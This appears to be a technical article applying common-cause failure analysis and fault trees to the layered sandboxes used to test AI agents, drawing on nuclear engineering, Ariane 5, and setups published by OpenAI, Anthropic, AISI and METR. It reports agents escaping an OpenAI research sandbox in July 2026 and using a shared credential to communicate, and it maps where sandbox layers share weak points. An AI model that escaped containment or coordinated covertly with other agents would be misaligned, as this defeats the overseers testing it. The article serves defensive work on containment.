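# Common-cause failures in layered sandboxes for testing AI agents

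## What a test sandbox must hold, and how its layers can fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more protective layers fail while each is needed. Engineers have studied such failures in nuclear power for half a century. They now also matter for artificial intelligence, because laboratories and government institutes test AI agents for dangerous abilities inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with several layers of protection. If a single flaw or password can defeat several of those layers, the sandbox is much weaker than one would expect from the number of its layers.

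### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

An agentic capability evaluation tests the limits of what an AI model can do when it acts over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a browser. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says that such evaluations usually test for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. In a cyber task, the tester may give the agent an input that triggers a flaw in a program and ask it to build a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that ExploitGym, a benchmark of this type, has 898 tasks. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

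These tests are hazardous because they measure the most a model can do. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and its developer adds classifiers, separate filters that block what the model fails to refuse. With these safeguards in place, an evaluator who sees a model fail cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling. Companies' safety policies therefore commonly state an intention to test models without underestimating their full capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the non-profit evaluator METR. Attackers can also often get round safeguards, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that a developer needs to know how much harm unrestricted access would allow.

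OpenAI's technical report on an incident of July 2026 says that the company estimates maximal cyber capability by running ExploitGym without its production classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also switches off some filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its tests as run under "deliberately permissive conditions".

In a released product, refusals and filters stop many dangerous actions before any computer carries them out. In these evaluations the computer carries them out, and the sandbox has to contain the effects. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much more the sandbox has to do as a result. After its agents escaped from their sandbox that July, OpenAI measured how readily models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and standing instructions that surround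 the public ChatGPT. This is one company's measurement on one benchmark, and OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary, but even a tenfold difference would be a lot for containment to make up.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, distinguish inner protections, the constraints that training puts on an agent's behaviour, from outer protections, the constraints built into its environment. They find that current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and think this is a mistake because the ability to break out of a test is the same ability the test is meant to measure. They conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target inside it. For example, if an agent has to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux system, the container may be easier to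 break than the library. Siddik notes, however, that researchers running capability studies tend to ask whether the agent completed the task, and to treat its network access and privileges as background detail.

### The layers, and what each can do

A layer is one barrier that should prevent, detect or stop an agent's actions outside the test even if the other layers fail. Six kinds of layer are common.

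| Kind of layer | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of code from its host | Confines the agent's programs to a container or virtual machine, away from the computer underneath | Prevents |
| Network boundary | Limits which other machines the agent's environment can reach | Prevents |
| Credentials | Limit what the agent can open with the passwords and access tokens it holds | Prevent |
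| Instructions to the model | Tell the model what lies outside the task | Prevent, if the model complies |
| Monitoring | Records activity and raises an alarm | Detects |
| Human response | Judges the alarm and ends the run | Stops |

Evaluators categorize the parts of containment in slightly different ways. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which introduces the institute's open-source sandbox software, classifies isolation by the tools a model may use, the host it runs on and the network it can reach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine sandboxes, outbound network restrictions, credentials and activity logs separately. Instructions to the model differ from the other layers because nothing enforces them. AISI has concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries, which would make instructions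 a useful addition to a sandbox but an unreliable safeguard.

The last column of the table affects how to count a sandbox's barriers. An agent has to get past every preventing layer in its way, so each one adds protection. Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alarm before the harm is done, so monitoring and response together make up one barrier, which fails if either part fails. To use invented numbers, if a monitor misses one event in 100 and the staff on call wrongly dismiss one alarm in 100, the pair fails on about two events in 100. A sandbox with three preventing layers, a monitor and a response team therefore has at most four barriers, not five.

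OpenAI concluded from its incident that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. Several overlapping controls are easy enough to arrange, but making them independent is much harder, and the whole numerical case for layers depends on that independence.

### One in a million, and what it assumes

Builders of nuclear reactors have long followed a principle called defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to instrumentation and control, *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), describes it as a set of concentric barriers, all of which must break before anything dangerous reaches people or the environment. In a reactor, the three classic barriers are the fuel cladding, the pressure vessel and the containment.

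Layering is attractive partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each of three layers fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is any occasion when the layer has to work. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of cases, or once in a million. Three mediocre layers would then be safer together than anyone could plausibly claim for one alone.

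The rule that holds in every case is longer. Write A, B and C for the failures of the three layers, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the layers fail independently, P(B | A) equals P(B), and likewise for C. Learning that the first layer had failed would then give no reason to think the other two were more likely to have failed.

Suppose each layer still fails once in 100 demands, but a tenth of those failures come from a single cause that defeats all three layers together. Reliability engineers call that fraction the beta factor. All three layers now fail together about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. An engineer who tested the layers one at a time would see no change, since each still fails once in 100. But once the first layer has failed, the second fails in about 11 cases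 out of 100 instead of 1, and once both have failed, the third fails in about 93. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would add almost no protection.

If each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were run once, and each run made one demand on these invented layers, the chance of at least one complete failure would be about 0.09% with independent layers and about 59% with the shared cause.

Even these calculations overstate the sandbox's reliability, because a rate like "once in 100 demands" does not describe software failure well. A pump fails more or less at random, but software, as the IAEA guide explains, does not wear out, and identical modules that receive identical inputs respond identically. Software fails when a latent fault meets a trigger, a condition nobody foresaw or tested, and it fails the same way whenever that trigger returns. In a power station, the triggers come mostly from the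 plant and its operators. An agent under test chooses many of its own inputs, can try again after a refusal, and may be good at looking for untested conditions. A layer's failure rate therefore depends partly on the agent. A more capable agent raises the rate for every technical layer at once, which already makes the layers less independent than their separate construction suggests.

### Three kinds of joint failure

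The analysis of common-cause failures developed around nuclear reactors. NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of safety issues, records an early concern about identical components exposed to nearly identical conditions. That concern later widened to include "domino" sequences and single faults with several simultaneous effects. NTNU's *Common Cause Failures*, a reading list from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, begins with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which assessed accident risk in American commercial nuclear plants, and continues with procedural guides from 1989, 1992 and 1998. The oil and gas industry added common-cause failures to its own standards. Digital controls then made software reliability part of the analysis. According to the IAEA, engineers had attributed common-cause failures in analogue equipment to slow processes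 such as corrosion, but a software fault can sit unnoticed in every copy until one event triggers it in all of them.

A *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety* found no standard definition of common-cause failure, but the published definitions share a core. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers failures of several items that result from a single cause and would otherwise be considered independent. An oil and gas standard, reproduced in the *Common Cause Failure* entry of the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon, adds that the failures "are not consequences of each other". The IAEA adds a time limit, counting failures as concurrent if the interval between them is too short for repair or recovery. In a sandbox that interval can be long, because if nobody notices that one layer has failed,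 nobody repairs it, and it will still be down when a second layer fails days later.

The term "common-mode failure" causes the most confusion. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) requires both a single cause and the same manner of failing, while IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* requires only the same manner and allows different causes. The first definition is more useful for sandboxes because it makes common-mode failure a special case of common-cause failure. Sandbox layers differ in kind, so a single cause can make them fail in different ways. For example, one mistaken change to a shared configuration might open a network route and switch off a log. A reviewer who searched only for identical components would miss this common cause.

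In a cascading failure, the loss of one layer causes the loss of the next. *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems* (Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, 2018) describes a chain reaction that starts with one component. The second layer would not have failed if the first had held, so a better barrier between them would help. In a common-cause failure, the second layer would have failed anyway because of a property the layers share, which engineers call a coupling factor. The remedy is to remove whatever the layers share, or at least to protect it.

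### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence and at an altitude of some 3,700 metres. The account of the failure in the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) includes examples of common-cause, common-mode and cascading failure.

The rocket measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer, gyroscopes and accelerometers. It carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran alongside as a back-up, and the main on-board computer would switch to the back-up if the active unit failed.

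Both units ran a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but the designers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that crews could restart a halted countdown quickly. Part of it converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds, the value exceeded that limit in the back-up unit, whose software registered an error and shut the processor down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.

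This was a common-cause failure because both units had the same design fault and the new trajectory triggered it in each. It was also a common-mode failure, since both processors stopped in the same way. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary, calls the two losses simultaneous. The board's more precise timing puts one just before the other, but this was not a cascade, because the active unit would have stopped even if the back-up had kept working. A third identical unit would have stopped too.

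After the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the forces tore the boosters from the main stage. The self-destruct system, the last layer, then fired correctly. The physical rupture of the links between the boosters and the core triggered it, so it did not depend on a reading from either inertial unit.

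The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the decision to shut down a faulty processor to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a processor makes sense after a random fault, because the spare is probably healthy. But this fault was in software that both units shared, so the shutdowns switched off, in the board's words, "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed the board's emphasis on software and attributed the accident to a failure of system engineering. The failure was common-cause on either account, because the two units shared the faulty requirement as well as the faulty code.

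The inertial units also had a good record, since the same type had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure. That rocket's trajectory could not produce a value large enough to trigger it. Nobody tested the units against the Ariane 5 trajectory, and the engineers replaced them with software models in the full-system simulations, partly because the units were already qualified. The board found that including the real units could have exposed the fault. Similarly, a sandbox's record of holding several generations of weaker agents is evidence about the demands those agents made, and a stronger agent may make different ones.

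## Listing the layers: what published setups contain

The first step in assessing a sandbox is to list its layers and what each one depends on. Docker's *Isolation layers*, the documentation for a product that runs AI coding agents, lists five layers: hypervisor, network, Docker Engine, workspace and credential proxy. To judge whether such layers would fail separately, an assessor also has to know which software enforces each one, which machine that software runs on, which passwords it accepts and who keeps it up to date. Any dependency that two layers share is a possible coupling factor.

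Four organisations have published enough for a partial list of their layers. OpenAI has described the research environment that its agents broke out of in July 2026. AISI has released its sandbox software and an account of one test setup, and METR has documented its evaluation platform. Anthropic's main account covers products rather than evaluations, but it is unusually clear about which part of the system enforces each restriction.

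### What each kind of isolation shares with its host

All four organisations put some barrier between the agent's code and the computer underneath. The available technologies differ mainly in what they leave shared between the two. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs request these through system calls. METR's *Isolation Levels* notes that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. An assessor therefore needs to find out which kernel the agent's system calls reach.

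Programs in an ordinary container make system calls directly to the host's kernel. The kernel limits which files and processes each container can see, but all the containers on the machine share it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that evaluation sandboxes often take this form. One kernel flaw could therefore compromise every container on a machine and disable any firewall or monitoring program that relies on the same kernel. Process sandboxes, which use restrictions built into the operating system, have the same weakness. Anthropic advises users of its process sandbox to choose gVisor or a separate virtual machine if they need kernel-level isolation.

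gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel and answers system calls itself. It handles most of them on the host kernel's behalf, as Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* explains, and so limits direct access to the host. An attack written for the host kernel meets gVisor's code instead. But gVisor is still a program on the host and makes system calls of its own, so the host kernel remains a shared dependency, behind a filter that restricts what gVisor may ask of it.

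A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, separates that kernel from the host, so an agent that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. A full virtual machine imitates most of the hardware of a normal computer. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, omits most of it, so it starts faster and has less code that could contain a flaw. Both kinds share the hypervisor and the processor with other virtual machines on the same computer, and only separate physical machines remove both dependencies. A hypervisor flaw could expose every virtual machine on the computer, and some processor flaws let one virtual machine read another's data even when the hypervisor works correctly.

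Sharing a machine can cause problems even if no program escapes its sandbox. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends a resource limit on every sandboxed container, because a faulty or malicious program could otherwise use up the machine's resources and disrupt other applications and system processes. If the sandbox's monitoring runs on the same machine, it could be disrupted too.

Evaluators can also nest these technologies. In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of agents' ability to break out of containers, AISI runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine. The container depends on the virtual machine's kernel and the virtual machine depends on the hypervisor, so the two barriers rely on different software. If ten runs share a virtual machine, they also share its kernel, and the hypervisor protects the host from them but doesn't protect them from one another.

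### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

Before July 2026, OpenAI ran training and evaluations in an environment it called container-as-a-service. Each run had its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so in principle an agent that escaped its container would still have had another barrier to cross. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

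OpenAI hosted its own instance of JFrog Artifactory to supply software packages, so containers did not have to contact public registries. A web cache gave some workloads access to internet content under centrally enforced controls. With these two services, OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and be able to trace a model's network activity. It describes the result as a balance between security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

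In an inventory, the package service belongs under the network boundary, the credentials and the separation between runs, even though its job was to supply software. Containers could send it requests and it could fetch material from outside, so a rule against direct connections from the container was only as effective as the package service's own restrictions. Many workloads also used the same credential for the service, and agents could leave files there for others to find, so it linked runs that the containers kept apart.

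OpenAI's report also mentions a parent virtual machine around the test sandbox, a security monitoring tool and on-call staff. It does not give the number of containers that shared a virtual machine. OpenAI also had automated review of the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but had concentrated it on internal coding agents rather than research workloads. An assessor should count such a layer for evaluations only if there is evidence that it covered them.

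This inventory was made with hindsight, after OpenAI disclosed the shared credential while explaining how agents had used it to communicate with one another. Someone who knew only that the design had a container for each run, a separate network boundary and an internal source of packages could easily have counted three protections and seen no connection between them.

### Anthropic's products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three sandbox designs for customer products, and Anthropic's evaluation sandboxes may differ from them. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose file system lasts for one session. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's computer. Its process sandbox blocks the network by default and allows writing only inside the user's workspace. Claude Cowork, an agent for general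 office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, under a hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

Cowork's virtual machine shows why an inventory should record where the system enforces each restriction. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms, of which two operate outside the guest kernel and would survive if the agent gained full administrative control inside the virtual machine. The guest itself enforces the other four, so they could all fail together. Anthropic deliberately kept those four minimal because it relies mainly on the outer two.

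An inventory also goes out of date. In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop (the program that passes messages between the model and its tools) ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved it outside because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent executes. But the agent loop now depends on the host, so an inventory of the first version would now be wrong about the loop.

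In Anthropic's experience, the established components (the hypervisor, gVisor and the Linux system-call filter) have been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork needs, and an outside researcher showed that data could leave by that approved route. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address grants access to every function available there. OpenAI's package service raises the same issue, so in both cases the inventory has to include what the permitted service can do as well as its name.

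Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. Corporate customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared only as an opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An evaluator who replaced containers with virtual machines could likewise improve isolation but lose some monitoring, unless the monitoring had its own data source inside the virtual machine.

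### AISI's toolkit and its cyber tests

AISI's sandbox toolkit, released in August 2025, extends Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for running evaluations. It launched with three plugins: Docker Compose as an easy way to start, Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the current Inspect documentation, lists eight options, including a "local" one that provides no sandbox. Knowing that an evaluator uses Inspect is therefore not enough to determine what kind of barrier surrounds the agent.

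Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This keeps the evaluation's code away from the agent, but every sandbox depends on the Inspect process. Tool code also runs in that process, except for work that the tools explicitly send to the sandbox. A web-search tool, for instance, can reach the internet even if the agent's container has no network connection.

When it released the toolkit, AISI said its primary concern was accidental damage to infrastructure. It regarded an attack from inside the sandbox on Inspect's own code as a possible future risk and was considering mitigations. It was also running more and more evaluations of agents' ability to escape. A barrier that works well against accidents may still fail under conditions it has not been exposed to before, as Ariane 5's inertial units did.

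The documentation also shows a possible common cause in the configuration. If the user supplies no settings for a Docker sandbox, Inspect generates a file that turns the network off. A file the user writes replaces the generated one completely, and unless it also turns the network off, Docker's default allows outbound internet access. The same file can also set the container's privileges and its access to the host's devices. Isolation and the network boundary, which look like separate layers, can therefore both depend on how one person edits one file. Inspect does block some dangerous settings, such as write access to the host's files, unless the user overrides the block.

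Maintenance is divided among AISI, other organisations and the user. AISI supplies the packages for Kubernetes and for two kinds of virtual machine, while other organisations supply some of the alternatives. Inspect checks that Docker has the features Inspect needs, but does not check for security updates. The user has to apply those to Docker, the container software beneath it and the host's operating system. Two evaluators using the same version of Inspect may therefore have quite different exposure to known flaws.

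For its own cyber tests in July 2026, AISI used virtual machines to separate agents from the rest of its infrastructure. It deliberately put no network boundary between the agents and the internet. AISI had general security monitoring on the systems, but no monitoring designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. It says all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.

*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment on AISI's research platform in which a complete open-source agent program ran inside the sandbox. At first, the institute blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to language models. The program needed these proxies because it called the model from inside the sandbox. In Inspect's usual arrangement, the calls come from outside, so the sandbox needs no such opening. The proxies would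 go into the inventory next to the network boundary, as OpenAI's package service does.

Organisations can also share a dependency. AISI has helped METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to adopt the toolkit's plugins. AISI reports that Apollo has abandoned its own framework and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says the Kubernetes plugin was designed in the context of the institute's own infrastructure. More users and contributors may find faults sooner, but any fault they miss is present in several evaluators' sandboxes. If two institutes test the same model using this shared software and neither sees an escape, their results are weaker evidence about containment than if they had used unrelated software.

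### METR's platform

METR's platform, Hawk, also runs Inspect and uses AISI's Kubernetes plugin. Hawk's documentation describes what the platform offers, not what METR uses for its own evaluations.

Hawk has two isolation levels. At "standard", the default unless the operator changes it, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the files that define the task determine its network access. At "strict", containers run without special privileges, the evaluation's overall settings determine their network access, and the platform uses gVisor or a microVM. If Hawk cannot apply one of the strict controls, it refuses to start the evaluation. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that the network is closed by default at both levels, except for connections within the sandbox and to the cluster's address directory. The program that runs the evaluation calls the model from outside the sandbox,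 so the agent never holds an API key for the model provider.

Setups at the "strict" level still vary. An evaluation at that level can have access to the whole internet if its settings grant it. Hawk's microVMs and gVisor cannot give the agent access to a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, by special permission. Some model providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises users to treat these tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk evaluations, unless the evaluation is about them.

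Hawk's documentation describes what its sandboxes share. They run on shared machines, and METR's architecture diagram shows them in the same cluster as the program that runs the evaluation. Their outbound traffic normally leaves through one public address. All the tasks in an evaluation use one access token for the proxy that leads to the models, so a restriction on provider-run tools has to apply to every task or none. METR's *Security* describes a single sign-in system for the platform's main server, the model proxy and the service that issues temporary credentials.

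The program that runs the evaluation is probably the most important of these shared parts. METR warns that an attacker who took it over could use its permissions to change the sandbox's network policies, and that Hawk's checks on individual containers would not prevent this. The network boundary therefore depends partly on a program that also handles the model calls and sends commands into the sandbox. One kind of microVM offers three network types. In two of them, a separate proxy outside the virtual machine enforces the rules, so an agent with full control of the virtual machine still does not control its network.

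### The inventory in one table

The table covers what each document states. The last column lists matters that an assessor would need to ask about.

| Setup | Applies to | Layers stated | Shared components stated | Not stated in the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research environment before July 2026 | Training and evaluations | Per-run containers, parent virtual machine, network controls, security monitoring, on-call staff | Package service and its credential; web cache for some workloads | Runs per virtual machine; settings of each workload |
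| Anthropic: claude.ai, Claude Code, Cowork | Products only | gVisor; process sandbox with user approval; virtual machine with network proxy | Guest kernel, for four of Cowork's six mechanisms | How Anthropic contains its own evaluations |
| AISI: Inspect sandboxing | Software for evaluations | Containers or virtual machines; network off in the generated Docker settings | Inspect process; configuration file | Each evaluator's choices and state of updates |
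| AISI: cyber tests, July 2026 | Evaluations | Virtual machines, general security monitoring, human response | One research environment for all runs | Hypervisor; runs per physical machine |
| METR: Hawk | Software for evaluations | Container, gVisor or microVM; closed network by default; model keys outside; optional human approval | Machines, cluster, model proxy and token, public address, sign-in system | Isolation level of METR's own runs |

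### What an outsider cannot learn

None of these documents gives a failure rate for an isolation layer. Estimating one requires the number of demands on the layer as well as the number of times it failed. Without the number of demands, even a record of no failures sets no upper limit on the rate. The closest published figures are for supervision in Anthropic's products. An automatic reviewer in Claude Code stops roughly 83% of the agent's overeager actions before they execute, so it misses about one in six. Users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, but this is not a failure rate, because many of those requests were presumably harmless.

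Configuration is just as hard to establish from outside. The documents mostly describe what a system can do or what its designers intended, but an assessment needs the settings used in a particular run. OpenAI's rules varied by workload, Inspect users can replace the default network setting, and Hawk may substitute gVisor for a microVM if a task has certain features. METR tells its users not to assume that gVisor is active without checking the final settings, which outsiders cannot check.

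The published documents also give little information about who is responsible for each layer. JFrog develops the package service's software, OpenAI hosted it, and Inspect's users are responsible for updates. But the documents do not show whether one team sets the firewall rules, updates the host machines and answers the alarms. If one team does all three, a single misunderstanding or missed update could affect every layer it manages. An assessor should therefore include people and procedures in the inventory, as well as software.

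Evaluators have good reason to keep some of this confidential, because a complete published configuration would help attackers and an agent with internet access could read it too. An assessor under a confidentiality agreement can fill many of the gaps. For those that remain, the cautious rule is to count a dependency as shared until the evaluator shows that it is separate. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence could understate the risk a thousandfold, as in the earlier three-layer illustration, whereas wrongly assuming a shared dependency would lead the evaluator to spend money on protection it did not need. The rule becomes useless if the inventory is nearly empty, because everything then counts as one layer and the assessor cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

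## Drawing a fault tree of a sandbox

An inventory lists the layers and what they share. An assessor can then draw a fault tree to find out which combinations of failures would let an agent act outside the test. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and traces it back to the faults that could cause it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) explained the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described as the leading technical source on the subject.

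### Choosing the top event

The analyst supposes that a failure, called the top event, has already happened and works backwards to its causes. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. "Something goes wrong during an evaluation" would be too general. "The agent breaks out of its container" would be too specific, because an agent can also do damage through a network route that somebody left open, without breaking any boundary. "An agent acts on a system outside the test" covers both cases.

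Every box in the tree has to state what the fault is and when it occurs. An open network route, for example, is a fault only during a run that the evaluators meant to keep offline, since some evaluations need the internet.

A fault can also occur without anything breaking. In one of the handbook's examples, a drawbridge opens because its attendant gives the order at the wrong moment. The opening is a fault even though the mechanism worked correctly. Sandboxes have many faults of this kind. For example, a package service that forwards an agent's request to the internet may be working as its developer intended, so an assessor who looked only for broken parts would leave it out of the tree.

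### Working downward through gates

Gates connect each event to its causes. An AND-gate means that all the lower events must occur to produce the one above, while an OR-gate means that any one of them is enough. If the lower events are independent and rare, the analyst multiplies their probabilities under an AND-gate and adds them under an OR-gate. Adding slightly overstates the result because it double-counts cases in which two events occur together. The error is usually within about 10% if the total is below 0.1.

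At each step, the analyst identifies only the immediate cause. Suppose device D should pass a signal to device E, and E receives nothing. The immediate cause is that D sent nothing, which could be because D received no signal or because D itself is broken. An analyst who skipped this step and wrote that D received no signal would leave out the possibility that D is broken.

The same shortcut is easy to take with a sandbox. If an outside system receives a request from the agent, the immediate cause is that some machine sent it, either the one the agent runs on or another acting on the agent's behalf. An analyst who went straight to "the firewall was open" would miss the second possibility.

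Another of the handbook's rules, called "no miracles", says that if a component's normal behaviour would help a fault spread, the analyst must assume that the component behaves normally. For a sandbox, this means assuming that a capable agent will find an open route and use it. The tree therefore doesn't include instructions to the model as a layer, which fits AISI's view that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. The assumption probably overstates the risk for an agent that has no reason to look beyond its task.

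### A worked example

The tree below has two gates and three basic events. Its numbers are invented, as are all the sandbox probabilities in the rest of this section.

```
An agent acts on a system outside the test
 └─ AND
     ├─ There is a way out
     │   └─ OR
     │       ├─ A: the network is open by mistake     0.01
     │       └─ B: an allowed service relays traffic  0.005
     └─ C: monitoring misses the agent's activity     0.1
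```

Each number is the chance that the condition holds during one evaluation, not during one run, because a route open by mistake usually stays open for every run until somebody notices. To keep the tree small, "monitoring" includes the staff who respond to alarms, and any alarm they act on is assumed to stop the agent before it reaches anything outside the sandbox.

With T for the top event, a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the tree becomes:

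T = (A + B) · C = A·C + B·C

The two terms on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. Either the network is open by mistake or a service relays the agent's traffic, and in both cases monitoring misses the agent. If the events are independent, the probability of the top event is (0.01 + 0.005) × 0.1 = 0.0015, or about one evaluation in 670.

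The firewall and the allowed service belong under an OR-gate because a fault in either one is enough to let traffic out. The service has to reach the outside to do its job, so the firewall lets it through. If the service relays the agent's traffic, the firewall's block on direct connections makes no difference. OpenAI's package service was in this position in 2026. With the OR-gate, a way out exists in 0.015 of evaluations. A designer can easily mistake the two for barriers in a row, both of which must fail, and calculate 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005. The correct figure is 300 times higher.

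### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose that everyone involved wrongly believes the environment has no connection to the outside. Nobody looks for an open route, so the route stays open. Nobody builds a monitor for outbound traffic either, because there should be no such traffic. Call this event S and give it a probability of 0.002. It belongs in the tree twice, once as a reason why there is a way out and once as a reason why monitoring misses the agent:

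T = (A + B + S) · (C + S)

Multiplying this out gives six terms: A·C, A·S, B·C, B·S, S·C and S·S. The letters stand for events, so S·S means "S and S", which is simply S. The terms A·S, B·S and S·C then drop out, because S is enough without A, B or C. Three cut sets remain:

T = S + A·C + B·C

| Minimal cut set | Probability (invented) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| S: false belief that the environment is sealed | 0.002 | 57% |
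| A and C: network open by mistake, monitoring misses the agent | 0.001 | 29% |
| B and C: allowed service relays traffic, monitoring misses the agent | 0.0005 | 14% |

The total is now about 0.0035, more than twice the earlier figure, and S accounts for over half of it despite being the rarest of the four events. In the first tree, the top event required two faults, so no single failure would let the agent out. Now S is a cut set with one member, because it can cause a pair of those failures by itself.

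The analyst has to simplify the formula before putting in the numbers. Calculating the two branches separately gives 0.017 for a way out and 0.102 for missed activity. Multiplying these gives about 0.0017, half the correct answer, because it assumes monitoring is no more likely to fail when a route is open than at other times. In this tree, monitoring fails in about one in five evaluations with an open route, compared with about one in ten overall.

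A shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. If the evaluators made the monitor ten times better, so that C fell to 0.01, the total for the first tree would fall tenfold, to 0.00015. With S included, the total would fall only from 0.0035 to 0.00215, because a better monitor doesn't help in an environment where the evaluators thought monitoring was unnecessary. Halving S would reduce the total by 0.001 and might require only a test of whether the environment is really offline.

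In the handbook's best-known example, the shared element is a relay. A pump fills a tank, which will burst if the pump runs continuously for more than 60 seconds. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it after 60 seconds if the switch fails. Both work through the same relay, so if its contacts stick, the pump keeps running whatever the switch and timer do.

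Vesely and colleagues use their own illustrative failure rates to calculate that this relay accounts for 86% of the chance of a rupture, a defect in the tank for the other 14%, and all the two-part combinations together for almost nothing. They recommend removing the timer and fitting a relief valve, which would respond to the pressure itself. A sandbox would have the same weakness if an automatic alarm and a human supervisor could end a run only through the same control program.

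### Searching for shared causes

In a real sandbox, unlike in an invented tree, somebody has to discover S. The handbook's method is to label every basic event with the properties that might link it to others, such as manufacturer, location, maintenance and operators. The analyst, or a computer program, then picks out the cut sets whose events all share a label. For a sandbox, the labels would come from the inventory and identify the software that enforces each layer, the machine it runs on, the credentials it accepts and the team that maintains it. If one team maintains both the firewall rules and the monitor, the pair A·C is a candidate for common-cause failure. The analyst still has to judge whether one mistake by that team could cause both faults, and Vesely and colleagues consider this final screening the hardest and slowest part.

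Analysts often list only cut sets with up to three events, because longer ones take more computing time and look negligible when the probabilities of their events are multiplied. But a single cause could make a set of five faults as likely as one fault, so the handbook allows for a selective search of the longer sets where a common cause seems possible.

A shared cause that affects only some members of a set cannot produce the top event alone, but it can make that event much more likely. Suppose three layers each fail independently with probability 0.01, and a shared cause defeats two of them with probability 0.001. The shared cause raises the chance that all three fail from one in a million to about 11 in a million.

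NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modelling common-cause failures, gives the search more structure by pointing to coupling factors in hardware, design, operation and environment. Analysts can turn each one into a question about a sandbox.

| Where to look | What layers may share | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Physical machines, processors, network equipment | If an agent took over this machine, or it stopped working, which layers would be lost? |
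| Design | Code, configuration files, assumptions | Does one program, file or belief determine whether several layers work? |
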